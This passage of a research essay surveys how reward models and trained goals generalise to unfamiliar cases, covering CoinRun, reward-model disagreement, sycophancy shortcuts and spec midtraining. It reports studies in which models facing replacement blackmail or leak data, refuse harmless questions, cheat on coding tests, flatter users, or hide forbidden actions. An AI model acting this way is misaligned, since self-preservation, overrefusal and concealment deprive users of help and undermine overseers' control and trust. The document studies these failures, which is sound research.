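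This bias explains both halves of the CoinRun result. "Move right" is simpler than "find the coin and go to it" because it does not require recognising a coin. Once some levels rule out moving right, the coin is probably the next simplest explanation for the reward. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay notes that astronomically many bizarre rules would also have fitted the mixed levels, and the agent learned none of them. The bias steered the agent away from those rules, but it also led the agent to learn "move right" instead of the intended goal.

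Langosco and colleagues suggest that training also favours goals that an agent achieves more often. An agent comes across keys before it can open chests, so collecting keys is easier to learn. They compare this with evolution, which selected for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love than about having descendants.

What counts as simple depends on the network, and people may not be able to guess it. Program length, the measure of simplicity in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof, by contrast doesn't depend on what a particular network learns easily. In the yellow line experiment, colour mattered more than shape, but *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more in its own mazes. Both experiments used the same general type of image-processing network.

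Brown and Young trained 298 agents to reach objects such as a red cross or a black diamond, some with one goal and some with two in succession. They then tested the agents in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs from a set that included a colour and two shapes that had never been goals. The researchers used the Bradley-Terry formula to give each object a score. In about 90% of the pairs held back for testing, these scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often. The agents had mostly consistent preferences about unfamiliar objects, although nobody had trained them to have any.

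Those preferences depended on earlier training, since agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training had moved on to a second. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the new feature much less. Brown and Young built a small mathematical model of this process and fitted it only to agents trained on one goal, yet it also predicted the choices of agents trained on two. This shows that a learner's treatment of unfamiliar cases can be partly predictable, at least for one kind of network in one kind of maze, though predictable preferences may still not be the intended ones.

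In the town, a bias towards simplicity might well favour the report function, because what people say is easier to detect than how they feel. Pretraining could change this by giving a language model a ready-made concept of contentment.

### Keeping several goals in play

A learner can look for several goals that fit the data and then find out which is right, instead of trusting the bias. Armstrong calls one version of this *concept extrapolation*, and his company, Aligned AI, built a method for it called ACE. In CoinRun, ACE starts with the usual levels, where the coin is at the end. It then explores levels with the coin elsewhere, without receiving any reward, and identifies both going right and getting the coin as goals that fit its earlier rewards.

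ACE can then try to pursue both goals, or show a person one picture for each goal and ask which deserves the reward. Aligned AI's baseline was a simple program that only moves and jumps to the right. The standard agent beat this program by a small margin. Pursuing both goals doubled the margin, and asking the person more than quadrupled it. In another test, every smiling face in the labelled pictures had a red bar under it and every frowning face a blue one. ACE separated the expressions from the colours, even though colour is much simpler for a network.

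*Diversify and Disambiguate*, a 2022 method from Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn, does something similar for classifiers. It trains the several outputs of one network to fit the same labelled examples but give different answers on unlabelled examples from the new setting. A few extra labels then show which output to keep.

Both methods need new situations in which the candidate goals lead to different behavior, such as levels with the coin in the middle, and somebody who can say which candidate is right. The original data contain neither. The correct goal also has to be among the candidates. If ACE had found only "move right" and "reach the wall", choosing between them could not have led it to the coin.

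One question was enough in CoinRun because anyone can tell which of the two pictures shows the coin. But a resident who sees two pictures of her neighbour smiling, one taken before the implant and one after, may see no difference between them.

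## Reward models trained on the same preferences that disagree on new text

Unlike the networks that learned to play CoinRun, which started with no knowledge, a reward model starts as a language model that has already learned a great deal about people. It may therefore need far fewer informative examples to learn what its developers intended. If pretraining reliably supplied the right concepts, reward models built from different language models should rate new text similarly after training on the same comparisons. Several groups of researchers have tested this.

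### Twenty-five models from one set of comparisons

In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) ran an early and unusually well-controlled version of this experiment at Google. They pretrained five copies of a language model called T5, using the same design and the same collection of web text. The copies differed only in the *random seed*, a number that set each network's starting weights and also determined which part of the collection it read. The researchers then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same data, changing only the seed, which gave 25 reward models. They repeated this for three model sizes and three tasks, including summarising Reddit posts and answering requests helpfully.

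The 25 models performed almost equally well on held-back comparisons. The largest ones picked the same summary as the human rater in 71.4% of pairs on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 percentage points. For helpful answers, the average was 69.2% and the standard deviation 0.6 points. These scores would have given a developer no reason to prefer one of the 25 over another.

The researchers compared the reward models' behavior in practice partly through *best-of-n selection*, in which a language model writes $n$ answers to the same request, a reward model scores them all, and the user receives the highest-scoring one. With 16 answers, two reward models that chose at random would agree about 6% of the time. Depending on the task and the size of the models, pairs that shared a pretraining seed chose the same summary or helpful answer 55% to 70% of the time, while pairs with different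 pretraining seeds did so 39% to 45% of the time. Two models with different pretraining seeds would therefore usually give the user different answers, even if they had the same design, were trained on the same comparisons and had nearly the same test score. Larger models agreed no more often than small ones.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the best two of sixteen answers may be about equally good. Eisenstein and colleagues also measured how highly the models scored one another's selections. With the largest reward models for summaries, a random summary scored 0.67 on average. The best of 64 summaries scored 2.88 according to the model used to select it and 2.35 according to models with a different pretraining seed. The improvement over a random summary was therefore about three quarters as large when the other models did the scoring.

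Reinforcement learning made the disagreement worse, as it optimizes for high scores much more strongly than choosing among 64 answers does. As a policy learned to earn higher scores from one reward model, the reward models agreed less and less on how to rank its summaries. Agreement fell most when the penalty for moving away from the original policy was weak, and it was lower throughout among reward models with different pretraining seeds.

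Newer models show similar variation. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models trained independently on the same data. Their scores for the same answer typically differed by about two points, enough in the Bradley-Terry formula to raise an answer's chance of being preferred from 50% to 88%. This figure may overstate the disagreement, because some of the difference may be a constant added to all of a model's scores for a question, which doesn't affect its ranking of the answers.

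### What averaging can repair

If reward models make different mistakes, developers can combine several of them into an *ensemble* and use the average score. Suppose a good answer deserves a score of 1 and an off-topic answer deserves 0. Four models score both correctly, but a fifth gives the good answer 1 and the off-topic answer 3, so it ranks the off-topic answer higher. The average scores are 1 for the good answer and 0.6 for the off-topic one, so the ensemble ranks them correctly.

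Eisenstein and colleagues found that an ensemble of reward models chose better summaries than a single model, and that ensembles did better when their members had less in common. They had their largest summarization reward models choose the best of 64 summaries, and an even larger reward model compared the chosen summary with the output of the original policy. The chosen summary won 85.3% of the time when a single model picked it, 87.3% when an ensemble of five models with the same pretraining seed did, and 90% when the five had different pretraining seeds.

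Averaging reward models can't remove a mistake that they all make. If five reward models have all learned the report function from the town, each gives the implant 10, and so does their average. The researchers also tried subtracting points when the models disagreed, but that can't help here because all five give the same score.

Errors of this kind occurred in the experiments. In the human comparisons about helpfulness, roughly 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists, so the raters had shown no liking for lists. Yet policies trained on scores from three of the five reward models, or from the ensemble, wrote about half of their answers as lists. In the second task, summaries grew to twice their original length and copied longer passages from the post. In the third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became very short and left out numbers, presumably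 because this avoided getting the numbers wrong.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that members of an ensemble tend to disagree about borderline cases close to their training data, where disagreement is a useful warning, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from that data. Agreement about a very strange option is therefore weak evidence that the shared score is right. According to *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), more recent ensembles and models made by averaging the weights of several reward models cope better with unfamiliar data but still have blind spots that a policy can exploit.

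### Freedom and love

Developers build reward models from language models that different companies have pretrained on different text, which could produce larger and more systematic differences than changing the random seed. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, looked for such differences in ten leading reward models that anyone can download. Six were built from Meta's Llama family of language models and four from Google's Gemma family.

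The researchers wrote 54 prompts. Half were variations on "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?", and the rest asked for the worst thing. Each reward model scored 263 words as possible answers to each prompt. The words came from a dictionary that psychologists use to measure two broad kinds of concern. *Agency* is about achieving one's own goals and includes "success" and "skills". *Communion* is about relationships and includes "love" and "friends".

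When prompted for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing, which would not happen if the models scored certain words highly whatever the question. The groups differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations, which Christian and colleagues call a medium effect. If the rankings follow a bell curve, a random ranking from the group expected to be higher would be higher than one from the other group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if the base model made no difference.

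The contrast was sharper at the top of the ranking, which matters most because training pushes a policy toward high-scoring answers. The researchers considered every token (a word or a piece of one) that the Llama and Gemma vocabularies share. On average, the ten highest-scoring answers for the Gemma-based models included five communion words (love and related words) and no agency words. For the Llama-based models, they included 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words, such as "Freedom" and "Opportunity".

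A second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns, gave a less clear result. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher than the Gemma-based models did, while the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. But for authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same models also ranked the words higher when the prompt asked for the worst thing. For these three concerns, the models may differ more in how they treat the words than in what they value.

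The ten models also differed in other ways, including size. Three of the four Gemma-based models were more than three times the size of any Llama-based one. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the underlying language models, before any training as reward models. Given the same prompts about the greatest thing, a small Gemma model assigned relatively more probability to communion words, and a small Llama model assigned relatively more to agency words. This was true of both the instruction-tuned versions and the versions with only pretraining. The researchers then compared the two families' instruction-tuned models in 21 pairings, with Llama models of up to 70 billion parameters. In all 21, the Llama model leaned more towards "Freedom" and less towards "Love" than the Gemma model, and the gap generally grew with model size.

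### How many comparisons remove the difference

Christian and colleagues also trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B, using identical comparisons and settings so that only the base model differed. They saved each model every 1,000 steps and used each snapshot to score the whole vocabulary. With 77,000 comparisons, the gap between the two models was widest at the start, narrowed over the first few snapshots, and stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing.

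Between the first snapshot and the last, the Gemma-based model came to rank "choice" higher and "neighbors" and "volunteers" lower, while the Llama-based model came to rank "marriages" and "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

The researchers then varied the amount of data, and in a further exploratory test they varied the base model. They also examined two reward models another group had trained.

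| Base models compared | Comparisons used in training | Gap between the two at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 77,000 | Narrower, but still present |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely gone |
| Qwen and Llama | 106,000 | Still present |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another method | More than 630,000 | Still large |

Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, leaned towards communion even more than Gemma did. During training on 77,000 comparisons, its gap with the others didn't narrow and may have widened. The last row of the table is harder to interpret because that pair's training method is designed to preserve the language model's ability to write, and may preserve its other leanings too. The result therefore doesn't show that ordinary training on 630,000 comparisons would leave a gap.

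These comparisons mostly concern everyday requests to chatbots, so few can have been about the greatest thing in the world. Even so, training on more of them brought the Llama and Gemma reward models closer together on that question. Ordinary judgments therefore seem to carry some indirect information about questions that nobody asked the raters, as de Font-Reaulx would expect. This gap was also at least partly due to a shortage of data, unlike the ambiguities in the reward-identification theorems, which remain even with unlimited data. But the runs covered only two dimensions of value, and agreement on those doesn't guarantee agreement on others. On questions that the comparisons barely touch, a reward model's scores may still depend heavily on its base model.

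One-word answers are also a narrow test. We can't infer from a high score for "Love" whether a reward model would favour a law that keeps families together over one that gives people more choice. Some of the same researchers had earlier found similar patterns in answers several tokens long, which slightly eases this concern, but those answers were still very different from decisions about real options.

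The study also doesn't show which reward models are closer to human values. It includes no human answers to the 54 prompts, and people would surely disagree about them, since freedom and love are both reasonable answers. The study therefore gives a developer who wants the model closer to human values no reason to choose Gemma over Llama. It does show that choosing either one also means choosing some values, even when developers train on exactly the same comparisons.

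### Reading the score in a different way

Even with the same language model and the same comparisons, the verdict on new text depends on how the developer gets a score out of the network. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two common ways. An *explicit* reward model is the usual kind, with an output that gives a single number. An *implicit* reward model has no such output. Its score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ depends on how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

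$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ is the language model now, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training, and $\beta$ is a fixed number that sets the scale.

The researchers trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer answers that agreed with a statement to answers that disagreed with it. They wrote four answers of each sort by hand. Both kinds of model ranked these answers perfectly, even for statements they had not seen in training. The researchers then paraphrased the answers. The explicit models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit models got only about 2% right, which means they almost always preferred the answer that disagreed. Training had raised the probability of the exact words in the agreeing answers. This can lower the probability of other words that fit in the same place, which are often synonyms.

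A larger test by Razin and colleagues made it less clear that explicit models are better in general. They trained both kinds on UltraFeedback, the broad set of chatbot requests, using six language models.

| Test | Explicit models correct | Implicit models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar kinds of request | 75% | 65% |
| The same requests, with answers paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| Mathematics and code | 62% | 72% |

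A developer who chose between them by their accuracy on familiar requests would have picked the kind that did worse on mathematics and code.

Benchmarks that use new prompts give a rough idea of how far reward models generalise. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, collected requests that people had sent to chatbots and that no earlier benchmark had used. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on these than on the original RewardBench, partly because they had to pick the best of four answers instead of the better of two. Malik and colleagues also found that the highest-scoring reward model is not always the best one to train with, and that results can be much worse if it comes from a different family of language models than the policy. Choosing both from the same family has a drawback, though, if Christian and colleagues are right that such models start out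 with the same leanings.

Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, tested whether reward models adjust to what a particular user wants. In one case, four answers explain what armed robbery is. A prompt asking for a precise legal definition should favour one of them, and a prompt from someone preparing a safety workshop for teenagers should favour another. The best of 24 reward models preferred the fitting answer in 70% of pairs. No model ranked it first among the four more than 49% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models wrote the answers and the tailored prompts, and people checked only a fifth of the cases, so some of the apparent errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

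### Shortcuts

Many of these failures come from *shortcuts*, surface cues that happen to correlate with the preferred answers in the training data. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) give response length, an agreeable tone and *sycophancy* (agreeing with or flattering the user) as examples in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that sycophancy persists in all five reward models tested, though the four newer ones did much better than the older one. Written instructions don't necessarily prevent it. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), a Gemma model chose between answers using the constitution for Anthropic's Claude, a written statement of how Claude should behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward model fitted to Gemma's choices rewarded it.

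Another shortcut is to treat refusal as a sign of safety. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes policies that were trained with a harmlessness reward model and then refused to answer "What are some of the health benefits of yogurt?" That reward model gave the refusals high scores, but a second one that was not used to train the policies gave them low scores. The disagreement exposed the mistake only because the second model had not learned the same shortcut.

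Developers can try to train a reward model not to rely on shortcuts such as length, tone and sycophancy. Ye and colleagues penalised a model during training when its scores correlated with these or other listed features. This reduced the correlations almost to zero, but accuracy on the original RewardBench was only slightly higher, at 87.8% compared with 87.0% for the best competing method with the same base model. Developers also have to list the shortcuts in advance.

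Removing one shortcut can also strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with a penalty for long answers. Its answers became shorter, but it also expressed more confidence and made more mistakes on open-ended trivia questions. Its score on a multiple-choice knowledge test stayed the same. The same training without the length penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy.

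Lamparth and colleagues prove that scoring a fixed set of answers can't show whether a fix removed a bias or moved it to another shortcut. Both kinds of fix can produce identical results on that set, even if testers know the true value of every answer in it. The damage appears only in the answers a policy gives after training on the altered scores. They therefore recommend examining those answers and tracking several features at once. None of the 30 published methods they surveyed reported enough evidence to show that it removed a bias instead of moving it.

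### A thousand comparisons about medicine

Training a reward model on a small set of comparisons about one subject can also change how it ranks answers on other subjects. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, started with a Llama-based reward model that scored sound advice above harmful advice in all 799 test pairs. They trained it further on 1,000 medical comparisons in which the harmful answer always won. The model then scored harmful advice higher in 86% of pairs from seven other fields, including law, careers and home safety. After training on 1,000 comparisons about money instead, the figure for the other fields was 97%.

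The rules "prefer harmful medical advice" and "prefer harmful advice" fitted the medical comparisons equally well, but the model's scores were much closer to the broader rule. As a check, Puri and Prakash trained the original model on 1,000 medical comparisons in which both answers were sound and the preferred one was more polite. The resulting model scored the harmful answer higher in only about 10% of the test pairs, so most of the effect came from the content of the comparisons.

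The change did not extend to every kind of question. On eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, the medically trained model scored the harmful answer higher in 17% of pairs and the financially trained model did so in 37%.

On RewardBench 2, an ordinary benchmark for reward models, the medically trained model's safety score fell from 96.3 to 85.3, but its overall score fell only from 83.8 to 78.5. An unmodified reward model based on Qwen scored 77.9 overall, so a developer choosing between the two by overall score would have chosen the model that had learned to prefer harmful advice.

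## The cheese experiment: identical demonstrations, different values learned

A reward model's scores for unfamiliar text depend partly on the base model its developers started from. Developers could try to choose the base model's leanings by teaching it the reasons for the intended behaviour before showing it any examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Model Spec Midtraining* and got two copies of one language model to learn different values from identical demonstrations.

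A *model spec* is a developer's statement of how its AI should behave, such as Claude's constitution. *Midtraining* is a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which the model keeps learning to predict text, but from a smaller collection the developers chose. In Li and colleagues' method, the collection consists of artificially generated documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it. Fine-tuning on demonstrations follows as usual.

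### Two explanations of the same cheese preferences

The demonstrations were conversations in which an assistant expresses preferences about cheese, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Someone with these preferences might like affordable things, like American things, or have opinions only about cheese. More conversations like these would not help to choose between these explanations.

Li and colleagues wrote two specs. One explained the cheese preferences by the value of things that are cheap and easy to get, the other by attachment to America. They then trained two copies of the base model Llama 3.1-8B, each on documents about a different spec, and fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese conversations.

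The copies then answered questions unrelated to cheese. The one that had read about affordability consistently preferred the more affordable items in areas such as art, transport and fashion. The one that had read about America endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Li and colleagues ran the training with four random seeds.

The researchers also trained copies on the documents and then on general instruction-following conversations that didn't mention cheese. These copies applied the values to new subjects less well. So the cheese conversations had an effect, even though they fit both values. They apparently made each model act on the value described in its documents.

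Researchers chose the model's inductive bias in advance in this experiment, whereas in CoinRun they discovered the agent's bias only after training, when they moved the coin. But the new questions were fairly easy, because the model only had to apply a familiar idea to familiar objects. A language model's training data includes a great deal about what things cost, and a bus is obviously cheaper than a taxi.

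The questions also changed the topic more than the task, since stating a preference about paintings is much the same task as stating one about cheese. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) trained models to give harmful answers on one topic (medicine, finance or sport) in one kind of task, such as tutoring or summarising. The harmful behaviour spread fairly evenly to the other topics but much less evenly to other tasks. A value that carries over from questions about cheese to questions about art may therefore still not affect how the model acts.

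### Office agents about to be replaced

Li and colleagues' larger test did change the task. A model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that it may be replaced. It can try to prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data or putting an employee in danger. The fine-tuning data contained only single questions with single answers, nothing like this scenario.

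The spec for this test explained how fear of termination can distort judgement, and why an AI with limited knowledge should distrust the thought that the ends justify the means. It also used Buddhist ideas about impermanence to encourage calm about being replaced. The researchers compared their method with fine-tuning on conversations in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, an established technique. The figures show how often each model took a harmful action:

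| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model's | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents about the spec, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Models trained on the documents first also needed fewer conversations. Li and colleagues varied the number of conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 and found that Qwen2.5-32B needed about one-fortieth as many if it had been trained on the documents. Qwen3-32B needed about one-sixtieth as many when the conversations contained no written reasoning, and about one-tenth as many when they did. With enough conversations that included written reasoning, however, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents. It then almost never misbehaved either way, so only a harder test could show whether the documents still made a difference.

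Conversations with written reasoning contain reasons as well as decisions, so the model that caught up may have been learning the same explanation from them. Its improvement therefore doesn't show that explanations are unnecessary.

Li and colleagues also compared three specs built around the same five rules. One gave only the rules, another added the values and motives behind each rule, and the third added enough detailed subrules to match the second's length. Both additions reduced harmful behaviour, but the explanations did more than the subrules to stop models from reinterpreting their own safety policies to justify doing harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20% of the time with only the rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. For Qwen3-32B the figures were 6%, 2% and 0%. Explaining a rule's purpose apparently makes the rule harder to reinterpret this way, as Badea and Artus would expect,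 though adding detailed subrules also helped.

### OpenAI's stories about good and bad AIs

Two months before Li and colleagues' paper, OpenAI published a much less encouraging result from a related method. OpenAI used documents from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which examined whether language models behave badly partly because they have read so many stories about AIs that behave badly. Tice and colleagues generated research papers, news articles, science fiction and other texts in which an AI faces a tempting choice, does either the right or the wrong thing, and has reasons for it. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, with these texts making up about 1% of the training data.

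The researchers then described situations to the models and offered a good and a bad action for each. An ordinary model chose the bad action 45% of the time, compared with 9% for a model trained on synthetic texts about well-behaved AIs and 51% for one trained on synthetic texts about badly behaved AIs. The texts covered the same situations as these questions, with thousands of texts for each. But the texts about well-behaved AIs also lowered the rate from 40% to 6% on a second set of questions that had no matching texts. Much of the benefit remained after later training as a chatbot.

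OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* tested this on a model about the size of o4-mini, a reasoning model from 2025. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AIs, another on 230,000 about badly behaved ones, and a third on no such documents. All three then learned mathematics, coding and reasoning, partly through reinforcement learning.

On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On seven tests of ordinary chat behaviour, this order mostly disappeared. The model that had read about good AIs and the one that had read about bad AIs scored similarly on five tests. On one of the other two, which measures concern for human wellbeing, the model that had read about bad AIs did better. Both scored at least as well as the model that had read about neither.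 In tests where the models acted as agents, including some coding tasks that a model could pass only by cheating, average scores did not differ significantly.

OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may have made the model more alert to the subject of AI misbehaviour, regardless of how the AIs in them behaved. If so, the model learned the documents' topic more than the conduct they recommended.

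### Why the two results might differ

| | Li and colleagues' office test | OpenAI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Discussions of a spec about self-preservation and the reasons for it | Accounts of fictional AIs that behave well or badly |
| Amount of text | 41 million tokens in the test of data size | About 340 million tokens |
| Later training | Conversations that demonstrate what the spec asks for | Mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training |
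| Situations tested | Agents facing replacement | Deception, sabotage, blackmail, cheating and others |

OpenAI says 340 million tokens may have been too few. Li and colleagues got a large effect from about an eighth as many, so the amount of text is probably not the main difference, although the models also differed.

A more obvious possible explanation is that OpenAI never showed its models demonstrations of the values in the documents. In Li and colleagues' experiments, documents without demonstrations had much less effect. The range of tests may also matter. Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation and tested for that, whereas OpenAI tested a wide variety of conduct. OpenAI's good stories clearly outperformed its bad ones in only one chat test, a blackmail scenario in which the model faces replacement, much as in the office test.

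Work at Anthropic suggests that the lack of demonstrations is only part of the answer. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about AIs that behave admirably. They then trained the models on a small, general set of conversations not designed to teach any particular behaviour. The rate of blackmail in a test like Li and colleagues' still fell from 65% to 19%. Stories can therefore change behaviour without demonstrations of that behaviour, at least when they come with a description of the character they illustrate.

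The benefit in that study also survived reinforcement learning, but that training rewarded harmless behaviour, whereas OpenAI's rewarded correct answers to mathematical and programming problems, which a model can produce whatever its values are. This seems the most likely explanation for the two companies' different results, but their models, documents and tests also differed in many ways, so nobody can isolate the effect of the training from these studies alone.

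Kutasov and colleagues also tested how much reasons matter when the demonstrated behaviour stays the same. They fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI turns down a chance to do something unethical in pursuit of its goal. Although the tests presented very similar temptations, the rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%. With new transcripts in which the AI still refused but more often discussed its values and obligations, the rate fell to about 3%.

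A dataset about a tenth as large did equally well, though it contained no such temptations for the AI. In its conversations, a *user* has an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit the constitution more closely, and without that step misbehaviour was 19 times as common. Training on the advice also improved scores on a broader audit more than training on near-copies of the test did.

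### How 164 examples outweighed an explanation

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) examined more directly how later training affects values learned from documents. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk might follow the Charter, a set of rules about skill, workload and whose turn it is, or pick the cheapest crew. They trained one model on documents about clerks who follow the Charter and another on documents about clerks who save money. They then trained both on 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew chosen under the Charter was also the cheapest.

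When the policies later called for different crews, the first model followed the Charter 90% of the time and the second chose the cheaper option 92% of the time. These results agree with the cheese experiment, but the models here had 110 billion parameters instead of 8 billion.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the demonstrations, or 2%, with cases that contradicted what each model had read. The Charter model, which had read 190 million tokens about the Charter, now followed it only 13% of the time, and the money-saving model chose the cheaper option 46% of the time.

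Baines and colleagues call the effects of midtraining brittle, but they can be seen more favourably. After the change, "choose the cheapest crew" fitted all 8,192 of the Charter model's demonstrations, while the Charter fitted only 98% of them, so preferring the first rule was a sensible response to the data. The documents had decided which rule the model learned only when both fitted the demonstrations equally well. Similarly, random coins in 2% of CoinRun's levels weakened the agent's preference for moving right.

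That is reassuring about options no human has judged, where the data fit both rules equally well, but less so about real training data, which contain mistakes. If raters reward a flattering answer in 2% of conversations, the wrong rule may fit those conversations better than the spec does. Mistakes in opposite directions don't simply cancel out. When 10% of the demonstrations favoured the Charter and 10% favoured saving money, the documents' influence weakened for both models.

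Another test by Baines and colleagues comes closer to the problem of unfamiliar options. This time the demonstrations clearly favoured the Charter but involved only five of its seven clauses. The large model followed the other two 19% of the time if it had never read about the Charter and 53% of the time if it had. For a model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 26% and 37%. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of those two clauses with general descriptions. For something like the implant, a developer can offer only general descriptions, since nobody has a real case to describe.

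The Charter's clauses are quite arbitrary, though. One says that if two crews have had the same number of voyages this year, the crew that has waited longer goes first, and a model couldn't infer that from the other clauses. Affordability, by contrast, is a single idea that applies to anything with a price. The Charter test therefore measures whether a model acts on instructions it has only read, and gives weaker evidence of whether it can extend a value it has grasped.

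Baines and colleagues also replaced demonstrations with reinforcement learning on cases where both policies agreed. In one Gemma model, reading about the Charter raised Charter-following by 34% after training on demonstrations, but by only 8% after reinforcement learning without written reasoning. Versions that wrote out their reasoning sometimes quoted the Charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway. This supports the idea that OpenAI's later training weakened the effect of its stories. Most of these results come from a single training run per condition in one invented world, and Baines and colleagues expect that leading companies have better methods.

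### Varying what a model reads in pretraining

Midtraining adds a little text to the enormous amount a model has already been trained on. Researchers can seldom change that earlier text, because pretraining a large model is so expensive, but Askin and colleagues did so with a small model in an artificial language. Each prompt in this language is a sequence of made-up items, and each task has two acceptable answers. In one task, for example, the model can give either the last item or the first. Neither answer is better, so the researchers simply labelled one "aligned" and the other "misaligned".

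They pretrained models on different mixtures of the two answers, fine-tuned them to give the aligned one everywhere, and then fine-tuned them to give the misaligned one for a single task on a single topic. They wanted to know how far the misaligned answer would spread to the same task on other topics.

For the easiest task, the pretraining mixture hardly mattered. Training on the task raised misaligned answers on other topics by 15% to 18%, whether such answers had made up about a third of the pretraining data or all of it. For the hardest task, the increase went from about 7% to 15% as that share rose. The models in this case had all learned the aligned answer after pretraining and before this task, so pretraining data can affect how a model generalises even after later training has changed its behaviour.

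The model was tiny and the questions were meaningless, but the result fits a plausible pattern in which pretraining matters most on the tasks a model has learned least well. Judging options unlike anything in its fine-tuning data may be one of those tasks.

### Knowing the values without acting on them

In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team followed up on Li and colleagues' work by trying to give good character traits to Gemini 3 Flash, a commercial model. The team used documents describing a world in which Gemini already had the traits, then conversations demonstrating them. The conversations improved behaviour on all four safety tests, including one in which the model plays a therapist whose client has delusions. The documents helped on most of the tests.

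In early attempts, Gemini learned from the documents to list the traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. Similarly, Baines and colleagues' Charter model described and endorsed the Charter about as often after the 164 contrary examples as before, so nobody could have learned from talking to it that it had mostly stopped following the rules. At Anthropic, models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think. Asking a model to repeat an explanation therefore can't establish that the model has adopted it.

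The Gemini team also had the opposite problem, in which the model applied a lesson too broadly. They wrote examples in which the model asks for clarification when a request is unclear, and it began doing so for every request, even "What is 1+1?" Each example was reasonable, but in all of them the right response was to ask. Gopher, a much less capable model, made the same mistake with "What's 6?" The team suspects that a good traits document should also explain when a trait does *not* apply. The document that worked best did this, but they didn't test its effect separately.

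In December 2026, seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Jack Lindsey of the same company gave a more pessimistic assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a judgement, not a measurement, but Lindsey's team investigates real incidents, including some in which Claude attacked outside computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions. His assessment is also compatible with the findings of Kutasov and colleagues, who reported large improvements on particular tests but warned that those tests could not rule out harmful behaviour elsewhere.

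### What the explanation means in a new case

Suppose a spec tells a model that clean water is good for the town because it makes people content, and that what people *say* about their contentment matters only as evidence of it. A model that learns this has a reason to give the implant a low score, even though no human has ever judged an implant. This one explanation rules out the report function and its many variants, which examples could exclude only one at a time.

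The sentence can do this because the model already has a concept of contentment from pretraining, and the implant clearly falls outside it. If the model's concept were instead one of looking and sounding content, the model could accept every word of the spec and still favour the implant. Kripke's sceptic can reinterpret the words of an explanation like any others. For a model trained on human writing, this problem is unlikely to matter for "contentment", but it is much more likely to matter in practice for words whose application people dispute.

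"Consent" is such a word in the case of the copied woman. A developer could settle her case by writing in the spec that consent depends on memory, on the body, or on who feels the pain, but each explanation favours one side, so the developer has to decide the case before choosing one. The model would then have a definite answer, but it would have come from the developer rather than the feedback.

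The cheese experiment has the same feature in a milder form. Both explanations worked, though they gave quite different reasons for the same preferences, so the method's success isn't evidence that either was true. If real people had supplied the preferences, they may just have liked the taste of cream cheese. Armstrong and Mindermann would call each spec a normative assumption. Writing the assumption down lets people see it and object to it before training begins, which is an advantage over leaving the choice to the network's biases. But people can only object to consequences they have thought of, and a spec's consequences for unfamiliar options are the hardest to foresee.

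## ReQueST: asking people to judge simulated situations before they occur

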